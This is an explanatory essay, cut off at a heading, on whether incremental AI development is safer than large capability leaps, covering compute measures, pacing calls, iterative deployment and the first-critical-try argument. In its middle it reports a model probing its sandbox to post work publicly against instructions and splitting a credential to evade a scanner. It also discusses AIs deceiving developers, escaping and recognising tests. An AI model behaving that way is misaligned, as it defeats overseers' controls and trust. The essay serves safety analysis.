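# Whether small steps in AI development are safer than large leaps in capability and scale

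## What a step in AI development is and how its size is measured

Companies build artificial intelligence (AI) systems in generations, each more capable than the last. They can keep the difference between generations small and study each system before building a slightly stronger one, or they can leap to a system far larger or more capable than any they have tested. People who work on AI safety, the effort to keep such systems from causing serious harm, have argued for almost two decades about whether small steps are safer. Supporters of small steps expect faults to show up in weak systems, where they do little damage. Some opponents reply that the worst faults appear only once a system is strong enough to do great harm, and others argue that small steps create dangers of their own.

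The question became practical in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The heads of other large AI companies joined the call, as Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*. Anyone who wants to limit the size of a step, or the speed of a series of steps, needs a way to measure it. Several measures exist, and they often give different results.

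### How developers build a model

Current AI models are neural networks, which are large collections of simple computing units, called neurons, with numerical weights on the connections between them. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by the weight on that connection, adds up the results and passes on a simple function of the sum. The weights and a few other adjustable numbers are the network's parameters. They start out random, and training adjusts them.

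In pretraining, the first stage, the developer feeds the network a very large body of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the network predicts each token from the ones before it. After every batch of text, an algorithm shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), describes the result as a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor, and sees most other techniques in modern AI as ways to harness the intelligence that pretraining produces.

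Post-training comes next. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to high scores. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that post-training teaches models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful and honest assistants. Microsoft AI (2026) followed the same order with its model MAI-Thinking-1, and designed the reinforcement learning so that performance would keep improving over many thousands of training steps.

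Then people use the model. Its parameters usually stay fixed from this point, but running it also takes computing power, and a model that works longer on a problem before answering often does better. Its ability can therefore rise a little without new training.

### Neurons, parameters and training compute

Developers usually describe a network's size by its number of parameters, which are mostly weights. They rarely quote the number of neurons, because a network stores what it has learned in its weights, and the number of weights does not grow in proportion to the number of neurons. A layer of 1,000 neurons with 1,000 inputs each has a million weights, and doubling both numbers gives it four million. The parameter count has itself become ambiguous, since many recent models use only part of the network for any one token. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, has 671 billion parameters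 and uses about 37 billion of them for each token.

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, takes account of the amount of text as well. For pretraining, a simple approximation gives it:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 comes from the work that each parameter does on each token. To make a prediction, the network performs one multiplication and one addition per parameter. To work out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much again, which makes two operations plus four. (For a model like DeepSeek-R1, only the parameters in use count.)

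Counting neurons or parameters can make a better model look like a large step backwards, as two models from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, show. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which took about 6 × 280 billion × 300 billion, or 5.0 × 10²³, operations. Chinchilla, in 2022, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 5.9 × 10²³ operations. The compute was nearly the same, and Chinchilla was the better model with a quarter of the parameters.

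Compute has since turned out to have a similar weakness. OpenAI used to increase training compute about 100-fold with each whole-number generation of its GPT models. On that trend, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ operations for pretraining, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, released earlier the same year. But GPT-5 did better on many useful tasks, including coding and search.

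Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the reduction to post-training. Until recently, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Around September 2024, new reinforcement-learning methods made it worthwhile to expand post-training. Epoch AI roughly estimates that these methods allow a tenfold cut in pretraining compute at equal performance. In its example, a developer that would once have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training gets the same result by spending $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training. The estimate rests on limited data and varies with the test. It also covers only the final training run. With experiments included, GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 did.

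Increasing scale still seemed to improve performance. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* draws a trend through eight Llama 3 models that Meta released in 2024, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and finds that GPT-4.5, with ten times the pretraining compute of GPT-4, performed at least about as well as the trend would predict. A bigger model beat a smaller one of similar design, but it could still lose to a smaller model with better post-training. An Epoch AI analyst told Transformer he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

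Limiting the size of steps by compute is difficult. Abilities rose a great deal in the two and a half years after GPT-4, although Epoch AI found that most of the best models from that period used less than three times its training compute. It is also unclear which compute to count. If a large model writes the training text for a small one, the large model's compute arguably belongs in the small one's total.

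### Effective compute, loss and performance on tasks

Effective compute is an attempt to measure the size of a step by counting better algorithms as well as added compute. The slide presentation *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* defines it as compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. If a new method achieves with one unit of compute what the old method achieved with ten, the developer's effective compute has grown tenfold, even with no new chips.

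Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured such gains directly. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text, trained models on combinations of the two, and compared the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better text was worth 12 times as much compute, and better model design 3.7 times. If the two gains multiply, a developer who used the same amount of compute in 2025 as in 2019 would still have taken a step of about 44-fold in effective compute. But their largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, tens of thousands of times fewer than Chinchilla, and the same factors may not hold for the largest models. Effective compute is always inferred, and the estimate depends on which old method serves as the baseline and which test is used to judge two models equal.

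Pretraining loss avoids the inference, because it measures the trained network itself. The developer sets aside some text that the network has never seen and records the probability that it gives to each token that actually comes next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

loss = −(1/n) × Σ ln(pᵢ)

Here n is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the network gives to the i-th token. Researchers also call the loss log-perplexity, because perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A network that gives every correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4 and a loss of about 1.39. If that probability rises to one in three, the perplexity drops to 3 and the loss to about 1.10.

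Pachocki wants developers to adopt loss as a common measure. They would need to test their models on the same text, since the same network predicts some material far better than other material. OpenAI tests its models on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss on this sample has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than before.

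Pretraining loss is also an incomplete measure because, as Kaplan points out, it does not depend on reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the clearest example, two OpenAI models with roughly the same pretraining loss. Measured by loss, the step from GPT-4o to o3 was very small, but the capability score rose from 127 to 149, and much of that difference came from reinforcement learning.

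A step can also be measured by performance on tasks, which is closest to what people worry about. Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one capability index, on which GPT-5 scores 150. Such an index reflects gains from any source, whether size, data or post-training. However, its points have no natural meaning, and a benchmark stops being informative once models solve nearly all of it. A developer can also choose an amount of compute before training and forecast loss reasonably well, but has to build the model to find out what it can do. So although measured ability is the right quantity to limit, nobody can check whether a model is within the limit until it exists. A limit on compute can stop a step in advance, though it may stop the wrong one.

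### Step size, pace and final level

Arguments about small steps often mix up three quantities. Step size is how much more capable or larger in scale a new model is than the last one that was tested and understood. Pace is how much capability developers add per unit of time. The final level is how far development goes before it stops, if it ever does.

Suppose one company makes its model 10 percent more capable every month, while another waits a year and then triples its model's capability at once. After twelve months, both models are roughly three times as capable as they were (1.1 to the twelfth power is about 3.1), so the companies have moved at the same pace in steps of very different sizes. A company could also take small steps at a reckless pace, or take one large step a decade.

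The record scores on Epoch AI's index follow a pattern like the first company's. From o3 in April 2025 to GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026, the record rose seven times, by less than three points each time and by 11.5 points in all. These steps were small if each model is compared with the one just before it. But the comparison that matters for safety is with the last model that somebody had understood, and the last two records, both from OpenAI, came 28 days apart. If it takes six months to understand a model, six monthly releases add up to one step.

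The calls for a slowdown concern pace. Amodei writes that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. Some of his critics care more about where development is heading, and smaller steps at today's pace would not satisfy them. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) compares the industry to a car doing 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. He argues that slowing to 50 does not help and that the driver has to stop. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, also wants a pause as soon as possible, but to gain time for an international agreement on a slowdown lasting many years.

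### Steps in training, in internal use and in release

What counts as a step also depends on the stage of development being considered. A company takes one step when it trains a stronger model, another when its own staff and software start using it, and a third when it releases the model to the public. Weeks or months can pass between these steps, and some models never reach the public.

Misuse by outsiders depends mostly on release, but recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better AI models that then do the same, needs no release because the work happens inside the company. Amodei names this process as the main reason progress has sped up since about the summer of 2026. A rule that covered only public releases would not limit it. Anthropic's first experiment with a limit therefore applies to internal use. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier,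 the company will not use that model for research on making future models more capable.

The public sees only releases, which can make a step look larger or smaller than it was. A company that trains four models and releases only the fourth appears to have made a leap, even if its engineers studied every model in between. Progress can also look gradual when a company makes a leap in private and then releases weakened versions one at a time. Effects on society may grow at a different pace from AI's capabilities, so *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* treats the speed at which AI improves and the speed at which its impact grows as separate questions.

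### Where the debate began, and what "continuous" means

In 2008, before today's AI models existed, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated how advanced AI would arrive. Yudkowsky thought that a system able to improve its own design would use each improvement to make the next and surpass everything else, perhaps very suddenly. Hanson expected gradual change, and thought the first such AIs would be human brains copied into computers. Machine learning then advanced much faster than brain copying, which made Hanson's version less relevant. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts that the AI researcher Paul Christiano took up the gradualist side, and that his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* revised some of Hanson's arguments and added new ones. Christiano's central claim was that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will have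 built a merely very powerful one, which will already have changed the world.

People soon labelled the two positions "fast takeoff" and "slow takeoff", and the labels have caused confusion. Christiano's test for a slow takeoff was that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 percent a year, several times faster than the world economy has ever sustained. Many writers now prefer the terms "continuous" and "discontinuous" progress. The textbook chapter *Takeoff* treats continuity as a measure of surprise. It calls progress continuous if it follows a pattern that people could have extended from past data, however steep, and discontinuous if it jumps well above that pattern. Slow progress can be discontinuous, with long flat stretches and an occasional leap.

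Continuous progress can also be very fast. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous because each point is close in height to the points beside it, but is still too dangerous to ski down. The essay discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI goes from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, with clearly superhuman systems less than a year later. This forecast doesn't require a jump in capability. A developer who divided the three years into 36 equal steps would have one month to study each new AI model before the next was due.

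## The case for small steps

In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, argues that a gradual transition to a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI) is better than a sudden one. He uses AGI to mean AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. He wants developers to deploy a series of increasingly powerful systems and learn from each, so that people rarely face a situation with only "one shot to get it right". OpenAI calls this practice iterative deployment.

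The case for small steps depends on four premises, any of which could be false even if the others are true. The first is that each system is similar enough to the last for experience with one to apply to the next. The second is that weak systems fail in small ways that people can correct. The third is that developers test their safeguards on each system before relying on them in a stronger one. The fourth is that society uses the time to adapt.

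### The next system resembles the last

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) describes the first AGI as one point in a series of steadily more useful systems, and concludes that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. The company previously thought of AGI as a single moment when its systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. If that were right, experience with weak systems would teach little about the strong one, and developers could practice only by treating weak systems as if they were dangerous. Even under its current view, OpenAI says that lessons from earlier models, or from other training methods, are "useful but not definitive" for future ones.

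In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) give the premise its most exact form, which they call approximate continuity. They assume that general AI capabilities grow fairly smoothly and predictably with computing power, data and research effort, without large jumps. Their plan relies on this assumption because they doubt anyone could prepare for an arbitrary leap. If developers went in a single step from today's chatbots to a system that could replace all human economic activity, they write, some major problem would very likely catch everyone unprepared. If capability grows smoothly, developers can prepare for the abilities that might appear over the next several increases in scale and leave the rest for later.

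The approximate continuity assumption relates capability to inputs such as research effort, not to calendar time. Shah and colleagues think that AI systems able to do expert machine learning research could speed up progress so much that capability appears to jump from one month to the next. The assumption would still hold, because research effort would have risen sharply too. They expect AI to do much of the safety work by then, so the labour spent checking each step could grow along with the labour spent developing it. A developer who follows this reasoning can accept a very fast pace as long as the checking keeps up.

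Shah and colleagues' argument does not require perfect predictability either. It allows for sudden improvements that are moderate, rare and narrow. A moderate improvement does not take a model from failing at a task to doing it reliably in one jump. The severe harms they worry about require complex plans, and a model that succeeds only occasionally will usually fail at some step. Sudden improvements must also be rare enough that a developer can deal with each one. And they must be narrow, because a model that suddenly becomes excellent at one skill is still held back by its other weaknesses.

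If progress is less predictable than that, developers would need wider and more expensive safety margins, with safeguards built for abilities well beyond the ones they expect next. They could meet a few surprises with emergency efforts, but Shah and colleagues consider this unsustainable as a general strategy. If progress were completely unpredictable, no developer would have the resources for adequate protection. A shift to a fundamentally different way of building AI would also undermine the assumption, and the researchers say they would then have to rethink their approach from the start.

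They consider the evidence for roughly continuous progress fairly strong. Large jumps are rare in technologies that many people are working hard to improve, scores on broad AI tests have mostly risen smoothly, and they find the specific proposals for a future jump unconvincing. But they point out that one kind of step needs no new model. Someone outside the company may discover a better way to prompt a released model or connect it to other software. If the method works for anyone with ordinary access, many users gain abilities that nobody has tested for safety.

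The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI relies far too heavily on continuity. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* (2025), he lists GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, o1 and the research tool Deep Research as plausible cases of discontinuous progress within OpenAI's own products. He accepts that AI will become much more useful before it can improve itself without help, but he worries that safety measures may stop working from one model to the next, or no longer match the threat, even if test scores rise only a little. This is a stronger objection than pointing to a jump in a benchmark, because the case for small steps depends on continuity in whatever makes the safeguards work, which a general capability score may not measure.

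### Weak systems fail in smaller ways

Altman favors learning by use mainly because planning in advance has worked badly. He writes that most expert predictions about AI have been wrong so far, so he prefers a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration. If developers are going to be wrong anyway, it is safer for them to be wrong about a system that can do little damage.

In July 2026, OpenAI published a detailed example involving a model it had built to work on a problem by itself for very long periods. The company had given some of its staff monitored access to the model. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the model soon misbehaved in ways that the company's tests had missed. In one case, staff asked it to work on a public contest to find faster ways of training a small language model, and told it to post the results only to the company's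 internal chat. The model instead followed the contest's instructions, which were to submit results on the public website GitHub. It spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it off the internet, then found one and posted its work.

In another case the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve. A scanner blocked it after detecting a login credential in its code. The model then split the credential into two disguised pieces, rejoined them when the program ran, and stated that it was doing this to get past the scanner. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from these incidents, retrained the model, improved its monitoring and then restored limited access. It reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

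The sequence is close to what Altman described in 2023, and it is good evidence that use reveals faults that tests miss. It is weaker evidence that small steps keep developers safe. Earlier models had stopped when the sandbox blocked them, so experience with them suggested that the sandbox was good enough. That experience became misleading when the new model was more persistent. Restricted access and monitoring limited the damage, and a company could take the same precautions with a model that was a large step beyond its predecessor.

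The correction was also incomplete. OpenAI closed the public submission quickly, but other contestants had already seen the method, and at least six later record-setting entries cited it. Nobody was harmed, because the model had only published a better training schedule. If it had published a stolen password or instructions for a weapon, closing the submission would not have undone the damage.

Some critics object to learning from public use. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, told Fortune that gradual rollouts may expose the public to harmful capabilities before anyone has fully dealt with them. He called OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public" (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). Failures of models still in development can also harm outsiders. *Multiple Polls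 Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta intruded on other organisations' computer systems in the months before October 2026.

Mowshowitz takes a middle position. He supports iterative deployment for current models with proper precautions. He thinks developers can be more aggressive with closed models than with open ones, because a company that keeps control of a model has better options if something goes wrong. But he thinks the practice is useful only if developers also use it to work out when to stop. Altman made a similar commitment in 2023, when he wrote that OpenAI would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the dangers of releasing models came to outweigh the benefits. He did not say what evidence would show that this had happened.

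### Developers can test safeguards early

Safeguards take time to build, and developers can rarely tell from a design whether it will work. Shah and colleagues want developers to prepare by forecasting what the next few models will be able to do. As models become better at hacking, a company can improve the systems that detect misuse by customers. Its engineers can also strengthen the sandbox that models run in before any model can copy its own parameters out of the company's computers. The forecasts depend on knowing what current models can do. Public use helps, since millions of users will probably find an ability that the company's own staff overlooked.

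OpenAI's changes in July 2026 show what such testing can produce. Its older controls blocked or allowed each action separately. The long-running model could reach a forbidden result through a series of actions that each looked acceptable, so the company built a monitor that reviews the whole series and can pause the work and alert the user. To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct than the older controls had, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. The company acknowledges that the test is limited because a model does not always repeat its misconduct when a situation is replayed. Still, a developer that had gone straight to a much stronger model would have discovered the fault in its older controls with that stronger model.

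Each step also gives safety researchers better tools. Altman writes that OpenAI's best safety work has come from working with its most capable models, and he expects AI to help people evaluate the outputs of more complex models. By 2025 the company had used AI-written critiques to help people notice flaws in a model's work, and had used the reasoning ability of its o1 model to improve that model's alignment. Large steps would also give researchers strong tools, but small steps let them use a model they already understand to examine one that is only slightly stronger.

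This part of the case holds only if developers spend the time between steps on safety. Altman says that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress has to increase. He also suggests that the most advanced developers may at some point need to agree to limit how fast they increase the compute used to create new models, which would directly limit the size of steps. Researchers have tested whether a safeguard that works on one model still works on the next.

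### Society has time to adapt

Altman argues that a gradual transition gives people, policymakers and institutions time to understand what is happening, adapt the economy and regulate AI. It also lets them work out what they want from AI while the stakes are relatively low. He considers this a reason to slow down at critical points even if developers have solved the technical problem of alignment.

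This premise is more about pace than step size. Progress can be approximately continuous at any speed, so continuity does not guarantee that society can keep up. Altman himself expects the last stages of the transition to go quickly even if it starts slowly.

Many people already feel they have too little time. Hendrix collected five national polls from 2026 in which 55 to 77 percent of American adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The polls worded the question differently, which may explain part of the range. They also measure how people feel about the pace, not how well institutions are coping.

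The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think society will have time to adapt in any case. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, uses "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world a great deal. They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, developing products that use them, and adopting those products. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can go, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect the transformation of the economy and society to take decades, even if methods improve very fast.

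In his slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan compares the process to the electrification of factories. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came after they rearranged buildings and working methods around many small motors, which took decades.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor point out that releasing a tool is different from people using it for something important. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT's users used them on any given day. Surveys found that a majority of American doctors used AI, but much of that use was for tasks such as transcribing notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11 percent in 2023 to 12 percent in 2024.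 Institutions can be even slower to change. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the effects of AI will arrive in small steps whatever developers do. That supports the premise that society can adapt, but it weakens the argument for limiting the size of steps in development. They draw this conclusion themselves, arguing that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it, so there is less reason to worry about how fast capabilities grow, and policy should concentrate on deployment.

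The historian of technology Lee Vinsel still agreed in November 2026 that the spread of AI looks ordinary, writing in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* that people are taking up generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, in "the most normal way imaginable". *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) concedes that effects may arrive gradually at first, but argues that a slow transformation can still be different in kind from earlier ones. It quotes figures from the original essay, according to which 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024 but used it for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

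Slow adoption is a good reason to expect jobs and institutions to change gradually, but a poor reason to expect accidents to emerge gradually, because an accident can happen before a model is widely used. OpenAI's long-running model got out of its sandbox while only a limited number of employees were using it. Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that they are more likely to be wrong if developers achieve recursive self-improvement. In 2025 they thought the field was nowhere close to it, but a year later Amodei named it as the main reason for the recent acceleration.

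### How step size affects total risk

A simple model shows which assumptions matter most. It is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Let the distance from today's AI to some much more capable system be 1, and suppose that a single leap across it has a 10 percent chance of ending in disaster. For a smaller step of size s, let the chance be

risk of one step = 0.1 × sᵃ

The exponent a determines how quickly the risk falls as steps get smaller. A developer who takes equal steps of size s needs 1/s of them and has to survive them all. If the risks are independent, then

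total risk = 1 − (1 − 0.1 × sᵃ)^(1/s)

Suppose the developer takes ten steps of size 0.1. With a = 2, each step has a risk of 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.1 percent, and the total is about 1 percent. With a = 1, each step has a risk of 1 percent and the total stays near 10 percent. With a = 0, each step has the full 10 percent risk, and the total rises to about 65 percent.

| Exponent | One leap | Ten steps | One hundred steps |
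|---|---|---|---|
| a = 2 | 10% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| a = 1 | 10% | 9.6% | 9.5% |
| a = 0 | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% |

Nobody has measured the exponent a for AI, but if capability grows smoothly, there is some reason to expect it to be above 1. A straight-line forecast from the latest point on a smooth curve is off by an amount roughly proportional to the square of the distance, so forecasting a tenth as far gives about a hundredth of the error. If disasters result from developers' forecasting errors and their likelihood is proportional to the error, then a is 2. Other risks hardly depend on how much better the new model is, so for them a is close to 0. For example, engineers may configure the sandbox wrongly each time they set up a new model, and more models mean more opportunities for that mistake.

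The calculation also assumes that developers learn nothing along the way, which understates the case for small steps. If each completed step halves the risk of the next, the total risk for ten steps with a = 1 drops from about 10 percent to about 2 percent. If each step reduces the next risk by only a tenth, the total is about 6 percent. With a = 0, halving the risk each time lowers the total from 65 to 19 percent, which is still worse than one leap because the first small step alone is as dangerous as the leap. Small steps help only if risk grows faster than step size, or if each step teaches developers something that lowers the risk of the next.

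Models that nobody has studied do not count as separate steps here either. If the developer studies only every fifth model of the ten, the total risk with a = 2 is about 5 percent instead of 1 percent. Robert Trager, a co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan he thinks iterative deployment works best when a company releases models very often with minor changes between them. He doubted that this described OpenAI, whose new systems could differ significantly from the old ones.

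### GPT-2 and the difference between release and development

OpenAI's best-known attempt at gradual release was GPT-2, a language model announced in February 2019. The model could write poetry and several coherent paragraphs of prose, but then often drifted into nonsense. OpenAI feared misuse, so it withheld the full model and released smaller versions first, with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May and 774 million in August. It released the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November.

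Many academic researchers thought OpenAI's caution with GPT-2 was excessive, and some suspected a publicity stunt. In 2025 OpenAI partly agreed with the critics. *How we think about safety and alignment* says that developers who expect a sudden leap to AGI treat current systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", and it uses GPT-2 as its example. It presents iterative deployment as the approach that replaced this one.

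Miles Brundage, who worked on the GPT-2 release and later headed OpenAI's policy research, accused the company of rewriting history. According to Nolan, he said OpenAI had released the model incrementally and shared what it learned at each stage, which was fully consistent with its present philosophy. He said none of the caution had been based on a belief in sudden progress, and many security experts had thanked the company for it. Brundage was more worried about the future, because he thought OpenAI was placing the burden of proof on people who raise concerns and would keep releasing models unless somebody produced overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

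Brundage has the stronger argument about the release. Publishing four versions over nine months and watching how people use each one is iterative deployment by any reasonable definition. Little went wrong, but that doesn't show that the caution was a mistake. Mowshowitz notes that critics had demanded immediate publication of the full model before anyone knew what its effects would be. Once a company publishes a model's parameters, anyone can keep a copy, and the company cannot take it back. In his view, the purpose of iterative deployment is to find out whether a model is harmless while the company can still switch it off.

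OpenAI released GPT-2 in small steps but did not develop it that way. It had trained all four versions before it released the first, and its February 2019 paper reported results for each. The smallest was about the size of OpenAI's previous model, GPT-1, and each later release had between two and three times as many parameters as the one before. But the full GPT-2 had about thirteen times as many parameters as GPT-1 and was trained on more than ten times as much text.

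The staged release gave outsiders time to look for misuse, the danger OpenAI had in mind. It could not have protected against dangers that arise during training or inside the company. If the full GPT-2 model had been able to break out of a sandbox, it could have done so in February, while the public was examining a version with one twelfth of its parameters.

### Models that the public does not see

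The same gap exists today, and it is a serious objection to any argument based on public releases. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim in geometry about how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart. The same long-running model later got out of its sandbox, which OpenAI described about two months after announcing the result. The public could not use the model, so people who judged progress by the products on sale were judging it by earlier models.

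The gap affects the four premises differently. Developers can learn from a model they keep to themselves, correct its faults and test safeguards on it. Internal use also exposes fewer people, and the company can withdraw access at once, as OpenAI did. But a company that relies on internal use loses the help of outside users in finding unexpected abilities. Society also cannot adapt to a system it knows nothing about, so small steps taken in private can still reach the public as a leap.

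OpenAI expects to hold back more in future if risks increase. It wrote in 2025 that it might limit a model to trusted users, or release tools and technologies that an AI has developed but not the AI itself. Either would reduce misuse, but the public would then be affected by a strong model without having any experience of it.

Outside inspection could make up for some of this. In 2023, Altman proposed that independent auditors review systems before release, and said that at some point they might also need to review plans before companies start training. He also wanted major governments to have insight into training runs above a certain scale. Inspectors with that access could measure the steps between the models that companies build, including models that never go on sale.

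## The case that one dangerous step remains however small the steps

An inspector could measure every step between models and still miss the danger if one small step changed what a model can do to the people testing it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued in the 2008 debate that progress would be sudden, and Nate Soares make this case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky founded in 2000. The "it" of the title is superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than people at every mental task. Much of the book is about why such a system would have goals incompatible with human survival. Someone who thinks extinction is unlikely could still accept the argument about steps.

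### Smooth causes and abrupt effects

In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to the book, Yudkowsky and Soares grant that AI progress looks incremental from some points of view. They deny that this makes the results tame, and they compare AI to nuclear fission. A neutron that splits a uranium atom releases more neutrons, which can split further atoms. Let k be the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. If k is below 1, a single neutron leads to this many in all, counting itself:

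total = 1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)

At k = 0.99, the total is about 100 neutrons, and then the reaction dies out. At k = 1.01, the total has no limit. The thousandth generation alone contains about 21,000 neutrons on average, and growth continues until the uranium blows apart or somebody intervenes. Adding a little uranium can raise k from 0.99 to 1.01, though each collision works the same way at both values.

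Small steps worked well for the physicists, though. In Chicago in 1942, Enrico Fermi's team built the first reactor in layers, measured the neutrons as the pile grew, and predicted when it would sustain a reaction. They had warning because, by the formula, the total rises from 10 at k = 0.9 to 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999. But Fermi knew from theory what to measure and at what value to be careful. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI developers know neither, and so cannot tell how close a model is to a threshold.

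Their evidence that intelligence has thresholds is the human brain, which has the same main parts as a chimpanzee's but is three or four times larger. Our ancestors' brains grew and improved in small steps, and the result was a species that went to the moon. The supplement suggests that a model three or four times larger than today's might be enough for a similar change, or that it might take a new design and a decade of research. It also concedes that language and science may not act as thresholds for AI, since AI models had some knowledge of both from the start. The brain comparison is therefore a reason to think such thresholds can exist, but it offers little help in finding one.

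### The first critical try

A threshold would be only an inconvenience if developers could recover from crossing it. In an essay published by MIRI, Yudkowsky argues that they could not. He calls a level of intelligence dangerous if an unaligned system at that level would kill everyone. Below that level, developers can make mistakes, notice them and try again. Their methods already have to work the first time they run a system at or above it, which he calls the "first critical try". More generally, at some point a system becomes able to defeat attempts to correct it, perhaps by deceiving its developers or escaping from their computers, and all earlier tests were on systems that could not do this. However small the steps, a series of models that ends above that point must include a first model above it.

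Yudkowsky gives several reasons to doubt that results from below the line apply above it. Developers cannot train a model by letting it do something lethal and then penalising it, so they have to train it in safe conditions and hope that its good behaviour carries over. Some faults also require ability, since a model has to understand its developers quite well before it can deliberately look more aligned than it is. Other faults require an opportunity, so a weak model that never overpowers its developers provides no evidence about what it would do if it could.

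One remedy he considers is to provoke the later problems early, in a laboratory. This works only if researchers foresee all the problems, manage to produce them in weaker models, and find solutions that still work when the real problems arise. He thinks this sounds hard, though not impossible in principle.

Yudkowsky denies the first premise behind small steps, that experience with one system applies to the next, but he needs to deny it only for the one dangerous step. He can accept the other premises, and even the approximate continuity that Shah and colleagues assume, because a model 2 percent more capable than its predecessor may still be the first that can misbehave without being caught or stopped.

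Suppose, as in the earlier risk calculation with invented numbers, that the risk of an ordinary step falls with the square of its size, so that ten steps carry a combined risk of about 1 percent. But suppose also that the step across the line carries a 10 percent risk however small it is. The total risk is then about 10.8 percent for ten steps and 10.1 percent for a hundred. Smaller steps remove most of the ordinary risk but don't reduce the risk of crossing the line. Only knowledge gained on the way can reduce that risk, so the dispute is about how much developers can learn below the line about systems above it.

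One reason to expect developers to learn something is that the ability to defeat correction presumably comes in degrees. With small enough steps, the first system that could succeed would succeed only rarely, so developers would see failed attempts before a successful one. OpenAI's long-running model evaded a safeguard in plain view and stated its purpose as it did so, although it was not trying to overthrow anyone.

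Yudkowsky expects a dangerous AI to give no sign of its goals until it is nearly certain to win. It would have to recognise when an attempt would probably fail and be patient enough to wait, and OpenAI's model showed no such patience. However, when developers see no attempts, they cannot easily tell whether a model is aligned or waiting, especially since some models can recognise when they are being tested.

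### Whether the argument needs a sudden jump

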